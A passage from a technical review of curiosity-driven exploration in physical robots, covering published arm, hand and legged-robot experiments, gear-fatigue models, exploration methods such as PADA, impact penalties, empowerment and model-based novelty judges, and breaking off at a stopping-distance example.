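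In *Learning Skills from Play*, Ngo, Luciw and colleagues (2012) gave a small Katana robot arm four coloured blocks and an overhead camera. The agent decided where to put the next block and used ready-made motions to reach, grasp and place it. For each stack height, a separate model predicted whether the block would stay put or fall, and the agent's reward was the improvement in that model's confidence. The agent got no reward for stacking itself, but it learned to stack because taller stacks gave the models something new to learn.

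This arm's gripper could not safely push against a surface and sent back no force readings, which Ngo and colleagues say they might have used as a pain signal. A person therefore acted as "safety monitor" and prevented serious collisions, for example by shifting a block slightly when the gripper was about to hit it. In a follow-up with the same arm, *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots* (Ngo, Luciw and colleagues, 2013), the arm's own software planned its motions. Grasps rarely failed, but when one did, the team reset the scene and the agent's learned values, then had the robot try again.

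That is a sensible way to study stacking, but it removes failures from the agent's experience. The agent could not learn that a grasp can fail, and the learning data would not show how often grasps failed.

### Later experiments with robot arms

More recent agents have worked from camera images and chosen from much larger sets of actions. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) used a Sawyer arm with seven joints and rewarded the agent for disagreement among five models. The agent picked one of 224 × 224 points on a table, one of 16 angles of approach, and whether to push or grasp, which makes about 1.6 million possible actions. All were pushes or grasps at the table, so the agent had no command for swinging a joint to its limit.

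The robot started each run with three objects in front of it. A person put out new ones after 100 interactions or when none were left there. The robot learned to interact with objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. In a test on objects it had not seen before, about 67% of its actions involved an object, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent with a prediction-error bonus.

Pathak and colleagues trained the two curious agents differently, so the 1% doesn't show that a prediction-error bonus makes a robot avoid contact. Ensemble disagreement doesn't depend on the observed next state, so they could calculate directly how to change the action to increase the bonus. The prediction-error agent had to learn from the reward alone, which takes far more data, and they report that its policy collapsed. They don't say how many hours the robot ran, and they mention no breakage.

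*Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also used disagreement as a comparison method. The study included a real Franka Panda, another seven-jointed arm, at a desk with a small drawer.

In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University let a Franka arm explore two play kitchens. The agent moved the gripper in all directions, rotated it, and opened and closed it, so it had much more freedom than the Sawyer. A trained network removed the robot from the camera images so that only changes to the surroundings counted. The agent earned a bonus for the amount of change it predicted and for disagreement among its models about that change.

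Cutting out the robot made a large difference. Mendonca and colleagues compared ALAN with LEXA, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty across the whole image. The arm filled much of the picture, and LEXA spent its time collecting data about the arm. When the robot later had to reproduce a scene from a photograph, using the data from its exploration, the success rates over ten attempts per task were:

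| Task | LEXA | ALAN |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 20% | 100% |
| Pick up the knife | 0% | 60% |
| Open the fridge | 0% | 70% |
| Open the top shelf | 0% | 80% |

ALAN's bonus probably gives the robot less reason to seek out its joint limits, since a strange arm pose earns nothing if the kitchen stays the same. But it also rewards the robot for hitting things. Mendonca and colleagues counted knocking over a pot as a successful interaction, and a hard knock may change the camera image more than a soft one.

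Exploration took about 100 to 150 attempts of 20 steps for each of six objects, or roughly 12,000 to 18,000 steps in all. A person stepped in only when the robot could not recover an object, such as a knife that had fallen down, or "for safety reasons". Mendonca and colleagues do not say how often either happened. The number of safety stops would have been useful, because each time a person had judged that the robot should not continue.

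*Domain Curiosity* (Arndt, Struckmeier and Kyrki, 2021) shows that curiosity can drive a robot to its joint limits, though only in simulation. A simulated Franka arm had to find a heavy box by touch. With an ordinary curiosity bonus, the agent learned to turn its joints steadily in one direction until they reached their limits. It did the same when trained from a different random start, but in a different direction. Arndt and colleagues think this happened because the box was too far away for the agent to find easily. In another of their simulations, where a puck lay within 10 cm of the gripper, ordinary curiosity led the robot to hit the puck instead.

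Their own bonus works like learning progress over a single step. The model predicts the outcome of an action, learns from what happened, and predicts the same outcome again. If the squared errors before and after are ε_pre and ε_post, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{control}} + \lambda(\varepsilon_{\text{pre}} - \varepsilon_{\text{post}})$$

The term r_control penalizes large motor forces and hard contact, and λ sets the balance. With this reward, the simulated arm swept across the table and followed the edges of the box by touch.

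Arndt and colleagues then ran the trained policy on a physical Franka. They collected 382 attempts with the box in 26 places. After about 3.5 seconds of an attempt, a separate network could locate the box to within about 6 cm. If each attempt lasted four seconds, the arm moved for only about 25 minutes in total. They did not run the ordinary curious policy on the real arm because they considered it unsafe.

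A reward for learning does not always keep a robot away from its limits. According to *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* (2023), an opinion article about humanoids, rewarding learning progress tends to favour goals that are easy to learn and to avoid the border of the robot's workspace, while a bonus for large errors pushes the robot towards it. But the iCub's reward for information gain, which is also a reward for learning, led the arm back to its cable limits many times.

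### The runs side by side

| Robot | Bonus | What the agent could choose | Protection | Harm or rescue reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO, Oudeyer and colleagues | Learning progress | Settings of three ready-made behaviours | No walking, soft playmat | None |
| Katana, Ngo and colleagues | Learning progress | Where to place a block | Ready-made motions, human safety monitor | A person prevented collisions; no count found |
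| iCub, Frank and colleagues | Information gain | Target poses in the middle half of each joint's range | MoBeE's repulsive forces | None |
| Sawyer, Pathak and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement | A push or grasp at a point on a table | Fixed types of movement | None; a person replaced objects |
| Franka, Mendonca and colleagues | Predicted change and disagreement about it | Movement of the gripper in any direction | Starts near an object, a person on hand | Resets for fallen objects and for safety, uncounted |
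| Franka, Arndt and colleagues | Learning progress over one step | Joint accelerations | Training in simulation, force penalty, soft controller | None |

### Why so little damage appears in the record

In the harm column, "none" means only that the researchers mentioned no harm. They were studying whether curiosity helps a robot learn, so they counted attempts, contacts and successes. None of them reported comparing the condition of the gears before and after the experiments.

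The runs were also short. The two iCub experiments add up to about 62 hours. If failures strike at random with a mean time between failures of m hours, the chance of getting through 62 hours without one is

$$e^{-62/m}$$

With an MTBF of m = 21 hours, the chance of a run without failures is about 5%, so such a run would make a much shorter MTBF unlikely. With m = 50 hours the chance is 29%, so the iCub's clean record can't rule out a breakdown every 50 hours, which would be a serious burden in a laboratory. Fatigue makes the record even weaker evidence, since a fairly new gear can run for a long time before the damage shows.

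The safeguards also make it hard to isolate the effect of curiosity. Nobody in this group tested the same bonus with and without a safeguard on the same physical robot, because the run without one might destroy the robot. LEXA on the Franka arm comes closest to an unmodified curiosity bonus on hardware, but the robot started near an object and a person could step in. Newer work still uses safeguards, such as the hand-defined safe states that limit skill discovery on real hardware in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*.

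Some of the riskiest policies are never run on physical robots. Arndt and colleagues ran their ordinary curious policy only in simulation, where it drove the joints to their limits, so it has no hardware result. Other runs may go unpublished because they fail early. If a robot strips a gear on the second day, its team has no learning curve to show, and may repair the robot, tighten the limits and publish only the next run. How often this happens is unknown, but it would make curious exploration look safer in published runs than it is.

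There are also few runs on physical robots to judge from. The 2023 opinion article notes that researchers had tested most intrinsic-motivation methods only in simulation, partly because of wear and tear. It proposes that robots learn from fewer movements by replaying past experience and practising towards goals. That would reduce wear for any given task, but even the first movement could still break a cable.

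## How quickly does exploration wear out a robot?

A robot that learns by trial and error can break its gearboxes within minutes, although the most detailed evidence comes from a robot without a curiosity bonus. Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft, can walk for more than eight hours without a breakdown under a pre-programmed controller. *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) reports that Leo's mean time between failures fell to about half an hour when it was learning to improve a gait that already worked, and to about five minutes when it was learning from scratch.

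### Broken teeth on the real robot

Schuitema (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*, first gave Leo an easier task than walking. He fixed its torso to a stand so it could not fall, and had one leg learn to put its foot on a step. Twenty times a second, the agent chose one of five voltages for the hip motor and one of five for the knee. It earned 100 points for touching the step with both heel and toe, and lost 3.75 points with every decision. The leg learned the task in about 15 minutes, not counting regular pauses to let the motors cool.

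The hip gearbox was damaged a few times even without falls. Schuitema left those runs out of his averages, so his learning curve covers only runs that the hardware survived. The toe sensor also jammed in the "on" position, which led the robot to learn to finish the task by bending its leg backwards and pressing its heel against its own torso.

In these experiments and in early walking tests, Schuitema regularly found gears with broken teeth, although the gears were all metal. He suspected that sudden accelerations were the cause, from the feet hitting the ground and from random changes in voltage, so he added elastic couplings between the motors and the legs at the hips and knees. At full torque, a knee coupling flexes by about one degree. Leo's sensors cannot measure that movement, so the learner receives slightly less accurate measurements of its leg positions. Schuitema also judged that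 learning to walk from scratch would involve too many falls for the physical robot, so he started it from a working gait.

### From a torque reversal to a broken tooth

The fatigue count J comes from Meijdam, who assumed that torque reversals cause most of the wear. The motor picks up speed as it crosses the backlash, which is about 0.01 rad in Leo's gearboxes. If friction is negligible and the limb is much heavier to turn than the motor, the peak torque on the gear is

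$$T_{\max} = T + \sqrt{T^2 + 2T\theta k}$$

Here T is the motor's torque, θ is the backlash and k is the stiffness of the elastic coupling. Leo's hip coupling has a stiffness of 106 Nm/rad, and the motor's full torque is about 2.5 Nm. That gives a peak torque of 5.9 Nm, more than twice what the motor supplies.

Hard strikes damage gear teeth far more than light ones. In Meijdam's model, the number of load cycles a tooth can survive falls with roughly the 3.8th power of the stress, so doubling the stress cuts the tooth's life to about a fourteenth. By the same formulas, a reversal at full voltage uses up about 30 times as much of the gear's life as one at a third of that voltage.

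A harder strike therefore has a smaller $N_k$ (the number of such load cycles the gear could withstand) and adds more to J. As an invented example, suppose a hard reversal has $N_k = 40$ and a mild one has $N_k = 1{,}200$. A robot that makes 200 hard and 600 mild reversals a minute adds

$$\frac{200}{45 \times 40} + \frac{600}{45 \times 1{,}200} = 0.111 + 0.011 = 0.122$$

to J every minute. The model predicts failure when J reaches 1, which takes about eight minutes. Without the hard reversals, the same gear would last 90 minutes, even though three quarters of the strikes would remain.

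Dividing by 45 assumes that all the teeth share the load equally, which is doubtful for a leg. The last gear turns with the joint, so a hip that swings through 60° uses only seven or eight of the 45 teeth, and those would wear out sooner than the formula predicts.

### Real gearboxes outlasted the prediction

Meijdam tested the model on the type of motor that Leo uses. He attached a 500-gram weight to the motor, 12 cm from the joint, to imitate the inertia of Leo's leg. The motor received a new random voltage twenty times a second, chosen from seven levels between full power forwards and full power backwards. The test involved no learning, and the motor had nothing to collide with. In a second test, the voltage could change by at most a third of its maximum at each step.

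| Signal | Predicted life | Measured life | Motor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random voltage | 99 or 298 s | 11,220 to 13,380 s (three gearboxes, all failed) | About 75 °C |
| Random voltage, limited changes | 9,769 or 25,934 s | More than 61,620 s (two gearboxes, neither failed) | About 55 °C |

The higher prediction in each pair accounts for the limb's inertia. Even so, the gearboxes with the random signal lasted nearly three and a half hours on average, about 40 times longer than predicted. The gearboxes with limited changes were still working after 17 hours, when Meijdam stopped the tests. Limiting the changes therefore made a real gearbox last at least five times as long. The model predicted that it would last nearly a hundred times as long, but the tests were too short to confirm this.

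Meijdam's model gives almost the same average torque for both signals, so the two motors should have heated up about equally, but they did not. The model leaves out the voltage that a turning motor generates, which opposes the supply and reduces the current. This effect would have reduced the current when changes were limited, because the pendulum then made larger, slower swings. The rapidly reversing motor ran only about 5 °C below its overheating limit.

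The test also casts doubt on the usual explanation for Leo's failures after five minutes, which Koryakovskiy and colleagues attribute to large and rapidly changing motor torques. Meijdam's bench motor ran for hours, even though it had a higher voltage and a stiffer connection than Leo's hip, both of which should shorten a gear's life. He concludes that random motions contributed little to Leo's five-minute failures, and suggests that falls and footsteps may have contributed more. Leo has several gearboxes and stops when the first one breaks, but that could explain only a difference of a few times, not the fortyfold difference between Leo and the bench motor. Random motions may still explain why the hip gearboxes failed most often.

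The five-minute figure is therefore best read as how long a whole robot lasts while falling, stamping and jerking its joints at once. It doesn't measure how quickly random torque alone wears out a gear.

### Less wear, more falls

Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared exploration methods in simulation, running each one 50 times with about 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) of learning per run. The methods included ε-greedy exploration, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and Meijdam's PADA ("previous action-dependent action"). Leo's motors have seven voltage levels, and PADA allows the agent only to keep the current level or move one level up or down. PADA-2 allows moves of up to two levels.

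| Method | Gear lifetimes used (J) | Predicted time to first failure | Falls | Walking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the best-rated action) | 68.7 | 4.4 min | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | 79.1 | 4.4 min | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | 58.3 | 5.2 min | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | 1.86 | 339 min | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.92 | 73 min | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with PADA | 2.94 | 378 min | 12,435 | 2,811 |

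(In one passage, Koryakovskiy and colleagues write that PADA "reduces" the MTBF, but their own results show a large increase. They also describe the combined method as having nearly the fewest falls, which its count of 12,435 contradicts.)

PADA cut gear fatigue by a factor of more than 40 compared with ε-greedy exploration, but the simulated robot fell about 45% more often, probably because catching a fall takes a quick reversal. If Leo starts to tip while pushing a hip forwards at full voltage, an ε-greedy agent can switch to full reverse at its next decision, a thirtieth of a second later. PADA protects the gear teeth by making the agent step through every voltage level in between, so reaching full reverse takes six decisions, or a fifth of a second, which may be too slow to prevent the fall.

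Koryakovskiy and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their results for PADA-2 support it. When PADA-2 was allowed bigger steps, falls dropped from 5,099 to 2,962 while fatigue rose from 1.86 to 4.92. PADA-2 also caused fewer falls than ε-greedy exploration and a sixteenth of the fatigue. The best methods therefore trade falls against fatigue, but a robot using plain ε-greedy exploration could reduce both by switching to PADA-2.

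Meijdam's own simulations of Leo had not shown the trade-off. PADA increased the predicted time to failure 108-fold, from about six minutes to nearly eleven hours, and he found no significant difference in falls. However, he ran each method only 15 times, so a moderate increase in falls would have been hard to detect. He used PADA only for the first half of the learning time, then lifted the restriction, which let the robot reach its normal walking performance. He never tried PADA on the physical Leo because its hardware was too delicate.

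He did run it on a physical pendulum, a much simpler machine, where it learned faster than the standard method. He did not run any gears to failure in that experiment, so the doubling of gear life he reports for it is a prediction from the fatigue model.

The model's error affects every lifetime in the table. If real gears last 40 times longer than predicted, as they did in Meijdam's bench test, ε-greedy exploration would use up about two gears instead of 79. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the test confirmed that smaller voltage changes make a gear last longer.

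The best method depends on what breaks first. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA or one of its variants for robots that can withstand falls but have fragile gears, and they include Leo in this group because of its aluminium gear. If Meijdam is right that falls and footsteps did most of the damage, PADA's extra falls could do more damage to Leo than its smoother torque prevents.

### Smooth noise does not guarantee smooth motion

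In the simulation, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise reduced gear fatigue only from 79.1 to 58.3, even though it changes gradually. The agent added the noise to its own preferred action, which could still jump from full forwards to full reverse. PADA reduced fatigue much more because it limited the change in the final command.

The greedy method added no random actions, yet it used up 68.7 gear lifetimes, with a margin of error that overlaps with that of ε-greedy exploration, where one action in twenty was random. Most of the simulated wear therefore came from the learner's own choices, and the random actions added little.

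When Koryakovskiy and colleagues switched off exploration after learning, the model predicted that the ε-greedy robot's gait would still break a gear in about 12 minutes. The robot had learned to walk with rapid voltage reversals. Training with both Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and PADA produced a gait with a predicted gear life of about 21 hours.

Slowly changing noise can itself cause falls. With the settings in this study, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise stayed correlated for about 1,000 decisions, or 33 seconds. It could push a joint in the same direction for several consecutive steps, which probably explains why the simulated robot fell every two seconds on average. When Koryakovskiy and colleagues applied the same noise to only one action in twenty, falls dropped to 2,098, close to the greedy method's total, but fatigue stayed high at 63.2.

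Full Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise also led to the best walking score, with long steps and a high leg swing. Over five runs per method, the foot averaged 0.87 m/s just before heel strike, compared with 0.66 m/s after ε-greedy training. For the same moving mass, each strike has about 74% more energy, which the fatigue count does not include.

Newer methods make the noise smoother in other ways. Raffin and colleagues introduced generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which computes the noise from the robot's current state and changes the formula only every few steps. Similar states then get similar noise, so the joints jerk less. Leo's results suggest that a simple check for any such method is to record the torque that reaches the gears and count its reversals, since smooth noise on top of an abrupt policy may reduce wear very little.

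### What carries over to a curious robot?

None of these experiments used a curiosity bonus, but some of the results should still apply, because torque wears a gear in the same way whatever reward the agent is pursuing. A curiosity-driven policy that reverses its motors as often and as hard as Leo's did will cause similar wear in the same gearbox. The number of minutes would differ for other gearboxes, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues note that hardened steel gears withstand reversals better than aluminium ones.

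PADA's protection should carry over too, because it restricts the commands and not the reward. A curious agent might learn that rapid reversals are hard to predict and repeat them for the bonus. Without PADA, it could make a full-voltage reversal at every decision. PADA requires two decisions to get from the lowest forward voltage to the lowest reverse voltage, so the agent could make at most half as many reversals, each at a third of full voltage. By Meijdam's formulas, the gear would then wear about 60 times more slowly in the worst case, provided that torque is proportional to voltage.

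The fall counts are much less likely to carry over to curiosity-driven agents. In Meijdam's simulation, for example, Leo lost 125 points every time it fell. An agent driven only by curiosity has no such penalty, and falling may earn it reward for a while.

Leo's early learning included something close to curiosity. Meijdam attributes the random motions to optimistic initialisation, in which the agent starts with a high estimate of every action's value. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to an untried one, much as it would with a count-based bonus. With seven voltages for each of three motors, Leo had 343 combinations to try in every situation, and nothing made it try similar ones in succession. A bonus for untried actions could therefore shake a robot about as badly as noise does. A bonus for unfamiliar states might be gentler, since smooth movements can also lead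 to new states.

Curiosity could also prolong the period of faster wear. In the simulation, fatigue built up more slowly after about 25 minutes, as the robot's walking improved. A curious robot's wear may not slow in the same way, because its bonus for any one movement fades and it then tries another.

Curiosity might also reduce total wear, which depends on both the rate of damage and how long learning takes. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that guided exploration might reduce gear fatigue and falls by making learning faster. If curiosity doubled the rate of wear but cut the learning time to a quarter, the robot would end up with half the damage, although a single bad fall could still break a gear. In *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, Koryakovskiy (2018) calls it reasonable to assume that faster learning prevents damage, but warns against treating this as settled.

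The fatigue count would also miss some of the harm that curiosity is most likely to cause. An agent that holds a joint against its end stop never reverses the torque, so J does not change while the motor heats up. To detect that harm, researchers would have to record motor current and temperature as well as torque reversals.

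## Can the curiosity bonus be changed so that the robot explores gently?

Designers can make a curious robot explore more gently by changing its rewards, and an experiment on a physical robot hand supports this. Researchers have penalised robots for impacts, reduced the curiosity bonus near danger, added a reward for staying in control, and used people or AI models to select which novelty is worth seeking. All of these methods need some way to recognise harm, and none guarantees that harm won't occur.

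### Charging for impacts

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot hand to be gentle even while it was still learning. A cap on motor torque would have been simpler. But some tasks, such as turning a stiff lever, need a high force for a moment, so the cap would have to allow that force all the time. They changed the reward instead, and charged the agent for impact, which they define as the rise in sensed force from one step to the next:

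$$m_t = \max(0,\ f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

A finger causes little impact at any step if it builds up to 20 N (about the weight of two litres of water) over several seconds, but a lot if it reaches that force in a fraction of a second.

Every touch starts from zero force, so some impact is unavoidable. The penalty therefore depends on a curve a(m), which gives the acceptability of an impact between 0 and 1:

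$$a(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda_1 (m - \lambda_2)}}, \qquad r_{\text{impact}} = -(1 - a(m))\,m$$

The full penalty is the sum of this term over the fingertips. With both λ values set to 2, as in the experiments, the penalty is 0.12 for an impact of 1 N and 4.99 for an impact of 5 N. If a finger reaches 5 N in five equal steps, the penalties total 0.60, about an eighth of the penalty for a single jump. The hand takes a new action twenty times a second, so the gentler press takes only a fifth of a second longer.

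Ideally, the curve would reflect the probability of damage. Huang and colleagues had too little data on damage to estimate this probability, so they chose the curve's shape by hand.

In simulation, with the penalty alone, the agent learned to avoid all contact and never stopped doing so. It was penalized for touching things before it had earned any reward for the task.

### Curiosity about the penalty itself

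A curiosity bonus can give the agent a reason to touch things again. The usual kind, which Huang and colleagues call dynamics-based surprise, rewards surprising joint movements and touch readings. It worked poorly here because the hand could earn it without touching anything.

Their alternative rewards surprise about the penalty. Five networks predict the impact penalty for each action, and their combined prediction has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The surprise S is high when the actual penalty was unlikely under that prediction:

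$$S = -\log \mathcal{N}(r_{\text{impact}} \mid \mu, \sigma^2)$$

The agent receives this bonus only when there is a penalty, so movements without contact earn nothing. Used alone, however, S would also reward a violent blow that the networks had failed to predict. The method therefore blends surprise with the penalty:

$$r = a' S + (1 - a')\, r_{\text{impact}}$$

Here a′ is a second acceptability curve of the same shape, applied to the size of the penalty. On the physical hand, its two settings were 2 and 1.5. Suppose that a light touch and a hard touch are equally surprising, with S = 2 (an invented value):

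| | Light touch | Hard touch |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 N | 5 N |
| Impact penalty | −0.12 | −4.99 |
| Weight on surprise (a′) | 0.94 | 0.0009 |
| Blended reward | 1.87 | −4.98 |

A light touch earns almost the full surprise bonus, while a hard touch earns almost none of it and receives nearly the whole penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to make contact and to do it softly.

The formula can still reward a 5 N blow, because S has no upper limit. The reward becomes positive when S exceeds about 5,300. If the networks predicted no penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.04, S would be about 7,800 and the blow would earn 2.3. This is a calculation from the formula, and Huang and colleagues report no such case. Their method makes it less likely, because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar contacts, which increases σ, and because the agent receives no surprise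 bonus until the networks have had time to learn.

### Results in simulation and on the physical hand

In simulation, the team first let the hand explore without a task. With dynamics-based surprise alone, the largest impact in each run was typically between 5 and 15 N. With the penalty added, it was typically between 0 and 5 N for both kinds of surprise. These figures exclude runs in which the hand touched nothing. The penalised agent with dynamics-based surprise mostly tried out unusual hand poses and seldom touched the block, so some of its gentleness came from avoiding contact. The agent with penalty-based surprise touched the block more often, and did so gently.

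The simulated hand then had to press a block with more than 5 N. An agent with only the task reward learned this quickly but struck hard. The agent with penalty-based surprise learned just as fast and pressed more gradually. In a harder version, any impact above 3 N "broke" the block. The agent with only the task reward now failed, because it broke the block a few times and learned to stay away from it.

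The physical robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons. Huang and colleagues chose it partly because its tendons make it prone to wear. They gave each method 25,000 training steps and repeated the training with three random starts. Only the agent with penalty-based surprise learned both pressing tasks. The agent with just the task reward learned the plain press. An agent acting at random and one with a standard prediction-error bonus sometimes hit the foam block by chance, often with impacts above 5 N.

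This is direct evidence that a different reward can change how hard a physical robot hits things, but the experiment was small. If each training step was one decision, a run lasted about 21 minutes. The impact values came from pressure readings that the team had scaled to match the simulated sensors, so they are less exact than calibrated force measurements. The software also prevented the agent from commanding a joint to move past its limit. Huang and colleagues expected gentler contact to delay damage, but they did not measure tendon or gear wear.

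### Cutting the bonus near danger

Another approach leaves the bonus alone in safe places and shrinks it near known hazards. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, start from ensemble disagreement and multiply it by the predicted chance of staying safe:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \sigma^2(s,a)\,(1 - B)^{\alpha}$$

Here σ² is the disagreement, B is the predicted probability of a catastrophe, and α controls how sharply the bonus falls. With α = 2, a state with a 10% risk keeps 81% of its bonus, and a state with a 90% risk keeps 1%.

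Before the method can do this, networks must learn B from examples that a person has labelled as safe or catastrophic. In simulation, each label took about a tenth of a second, but labelling lasted about three hours for a sliding puck and a two-jointed arm, and five hours for a four-legged robot. To collect enough catastrophes, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon. On a physical robot, collecting the same data would require repeated collisions, or a person stopping the robot just before each one.

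In the simulated puck tasks, the finished system had almost no catastrophes. But it also penalised risky states, looked several steps ahead and replaced dangerous actions, so we can infer little from this result about how much the smaller bonus contributed.

The danger predictor is least reliable in places unlike its training examples, which is where curiosity tends to send the robot. If nobody has labelled a staircase and the networks estimate its risk at 5%, the staircase keeps 90% of its bonus, and its novelty may draw the robot there.

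### Rewarding control as well as novelty

A reward for competence may need fewer labels, because it favours states in which the robot's actions still make a difference. One measure is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an action A can carry about the next state S′:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Suppose a joint can move left, stay still or move right. In the middle of its range, each command has a different result, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At the right-hand stop, "move right" has the same result as "stay still", so empowerment drops to 1 bit. If the robot is stuck on its back and no command changes anything that matters, empowerment is close to zero. Rewarding empowerment can therefore discourage a robot from entering irreversible states without anyone having to list those states.

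Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this in a simulated grid world with deadly lava and patches of ice on which the agent slid unpredictably. They gave each agent 10,000 steps and repeated the test five times. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its random behaviour and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than agents given either reward alone.

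The advantage was smaller when Mantiuk and colleagues used an agent that had to learn its own description of the world from images, which is closer to a robot's situation. Even the simpler agent avoided uncontrollable places only once it had recognised them, and a real robot could fall before it learned to do so. Like novelty bonuses, empowerment also doesn't account for gradual wear.

Replacing curiosity with competence could make a robot learn less. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 bonuses in simulation by how well the resulting world models, which predict the effects of actions, supported later tasks. Curiosity bonuses did best overall. Many competence bonuses beat random exploration in tasks with joint readings but gave no benefit in a game that the agent saw as images. The comparison did not measure harm, but its results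 favour adding a competence reward to curiosity over using competence alone.

### Letting people or AI models judge novelty

*SENSEI* (2025) describes a robot at a desk that could explore by hitting the desk at different speeds. Each speed is new to the robot, but few people would want it to try them all. The method steers exploration towards what people would find interesting, as estimated by a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text.

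A simpler version multiplies the bonus by a score for each state. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) applied this to a skill-discovery method called METRA in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*. States that matched what the designers wanted kept their full reward, and all others earned nothing. For a simulated two-legged "cheetah" with joint readings, the designers asked ChatGPT or Claude to write the scoring rule, which counted a body angle above 90° as a flip. When the agent worked from images, they used a model called CLIP to classify each image as closer to "agent flips over" or "agent stands normally".

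In the image-based test, the unguided agent flipped in more than 70% of episodes, and guidance cut this sharply. The result depended on the judge's accuracy: when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the scores, the agent flipped more often. They also tested Kim and colleagues' method, which learns from videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour. With that method, the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The method's network based its scores partly on the colour of the ground, so it gave high scores to flips that it had not been trained on.

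People can also supply the judgements directly, and they may not need to supply many. In Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, the labels "good", "neutral" or "bad" apply to clips of 20 steps, and states that resemble labelled ones inherit their scores. One test told a simulated four-legged robot to stay in the north of an area. Its score rose by one for each safe square it visited and fell by one for each unsafe square:

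| Guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (METRA) | −1,426 |
| 10 labels | 801 |
| 20 labels | 1,036 |
| 40 labels | 1,333 |

A program with fixed rules supplied these labels, so the study does not show how well people would do. Luan and colleagues imitated human mistakes by mislabelling states near the boundary, which lowered the 40-label score to 1,084 at worst. In another simulated task with scattered hazards, the agent scored an average of −20.8 even with hand-designed guidance, which means it visited more unsafe squares than safe ones.

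Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, applied the idea to a physical UR5e robot arm. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of a curiosity bonus. GPT-4o looks at the objects on a table and proposes an arrangement that the robot has not yet seen. In a second step, it rejects plans that look unstable or impossible, such as putting a cup on a full tray. The arm then carries out an accepted plan with ready-made pick-and-place motions. The system produced slightly less variety than a human expert using the same motions.

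The checking step could prevent some collisions and falling objects, but much of the protection probably came from the ready-made motions, as with the block-stacking Katana. Lee and colleagues measured the variety of the arrangements, not contact forces, so their experiment can't show whether the arm explored more gently.

### A price on harm does not forbid it

Penalties and smaller bonuses discourage harm, but a large enough reward can outweigh them. In the simulated fragile-block task of Huang and colleagues, breaking the block carried a penalty of 0.5 and a successful press earned 5. With those values alone, trying is worthwhile if more than one attempt in eleven succeeds. The impact penalty adds at least 2.6 to the penalty for each break, which raises the break-even point to roughly two successes in five attempts, so an agent could still gain reward overall while breaking nearly three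 blocks for every two successful presses.

Huang and colleagues accept this trade-off. They see a high task reward as the designer's way of signalling that rougher contact is acceptable. That makes sense when the damage is a bruised piece of fruit, but is harder to defend when one blow can snap a tendon. Constrained exploration instead limits the expected cost, whatever the reward.

The trade-off between easier learning and lower impact also depends on settings that somebody has to choose. Raising the threshold in the curve a′ makes a task easier to learn but increases the average impact. Giving a setting the wrong sign can be worse than getting its size wrong. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), which guides skill discovery with human preferences, warns that a negative weight on those preferences can produce skills that go against human values.

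Even with well-chosen settings, the penalty cannot account for harm that the robot does not sense. The Shadow Hand measured force only at its fingertips, so hitting the table with a knuckle would have brought no penalty. Holding a fingertip hard against something also added no penalty after the initial press, because the penalty counts only increases in force. Gear fatigue from repeated torque reversals would go unpenalized too, unless the fingertip sensors registered the reversals. A camera-based judge can detect a robot flipping over but not a worn tooth inside a gearbox.

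Huang and colleagues suggest extending their penalty to total force or motor torque. That would penalize a finger that keeps straining against an object, but the designer would have to decide how much strain should be penalized as heavily as one hard knock. The penalty would still come only after the force had reached the robot's joints.

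## Can a safety layer stop harmful actions before they reach the motors?

A safety layer can stop many harmful actions before they reach the motors. It checks each command and changes or blocks unsafe ones, whereas a penalty takes effect only after an impact. Safety layers have kept a physical robot arm within its limits and prevented almost all falls in a four-legged robot while the robots were learning. How well a layer works depends on how early it acts and how accurately it predicts the robot's motion.

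### Clipping and stopping distance

The simplest layer clips each command. If a commanded joint angle, speed or torque is outside a fixed range, the layer sends the nearest permitted value. The designer only needs to know the range. PADA, which protected the simulated Leo's gears, similarly clips the change in voltage.

Clipping a command does not remove the momentum a joint already has. Suppose a joint is moving at v = 1.5 rad/s and can brake at a = 5 rad/s². The distance it needs to stop is

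$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 5} = 0.225 \text{ rad}$$

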